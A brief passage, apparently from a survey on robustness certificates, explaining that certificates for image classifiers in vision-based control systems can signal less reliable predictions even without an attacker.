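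Some uses of certificates do not require a model of the attacker. Mangal and colleagues point to work on vision-based control systems in which a more accurate image classifier leads to stronger safety proofs for the whole system. Classifiers trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where their decision was locally constant. A control system could therefore treat a failed certificate as a sign that a prediction is less reliable, even without an attack.
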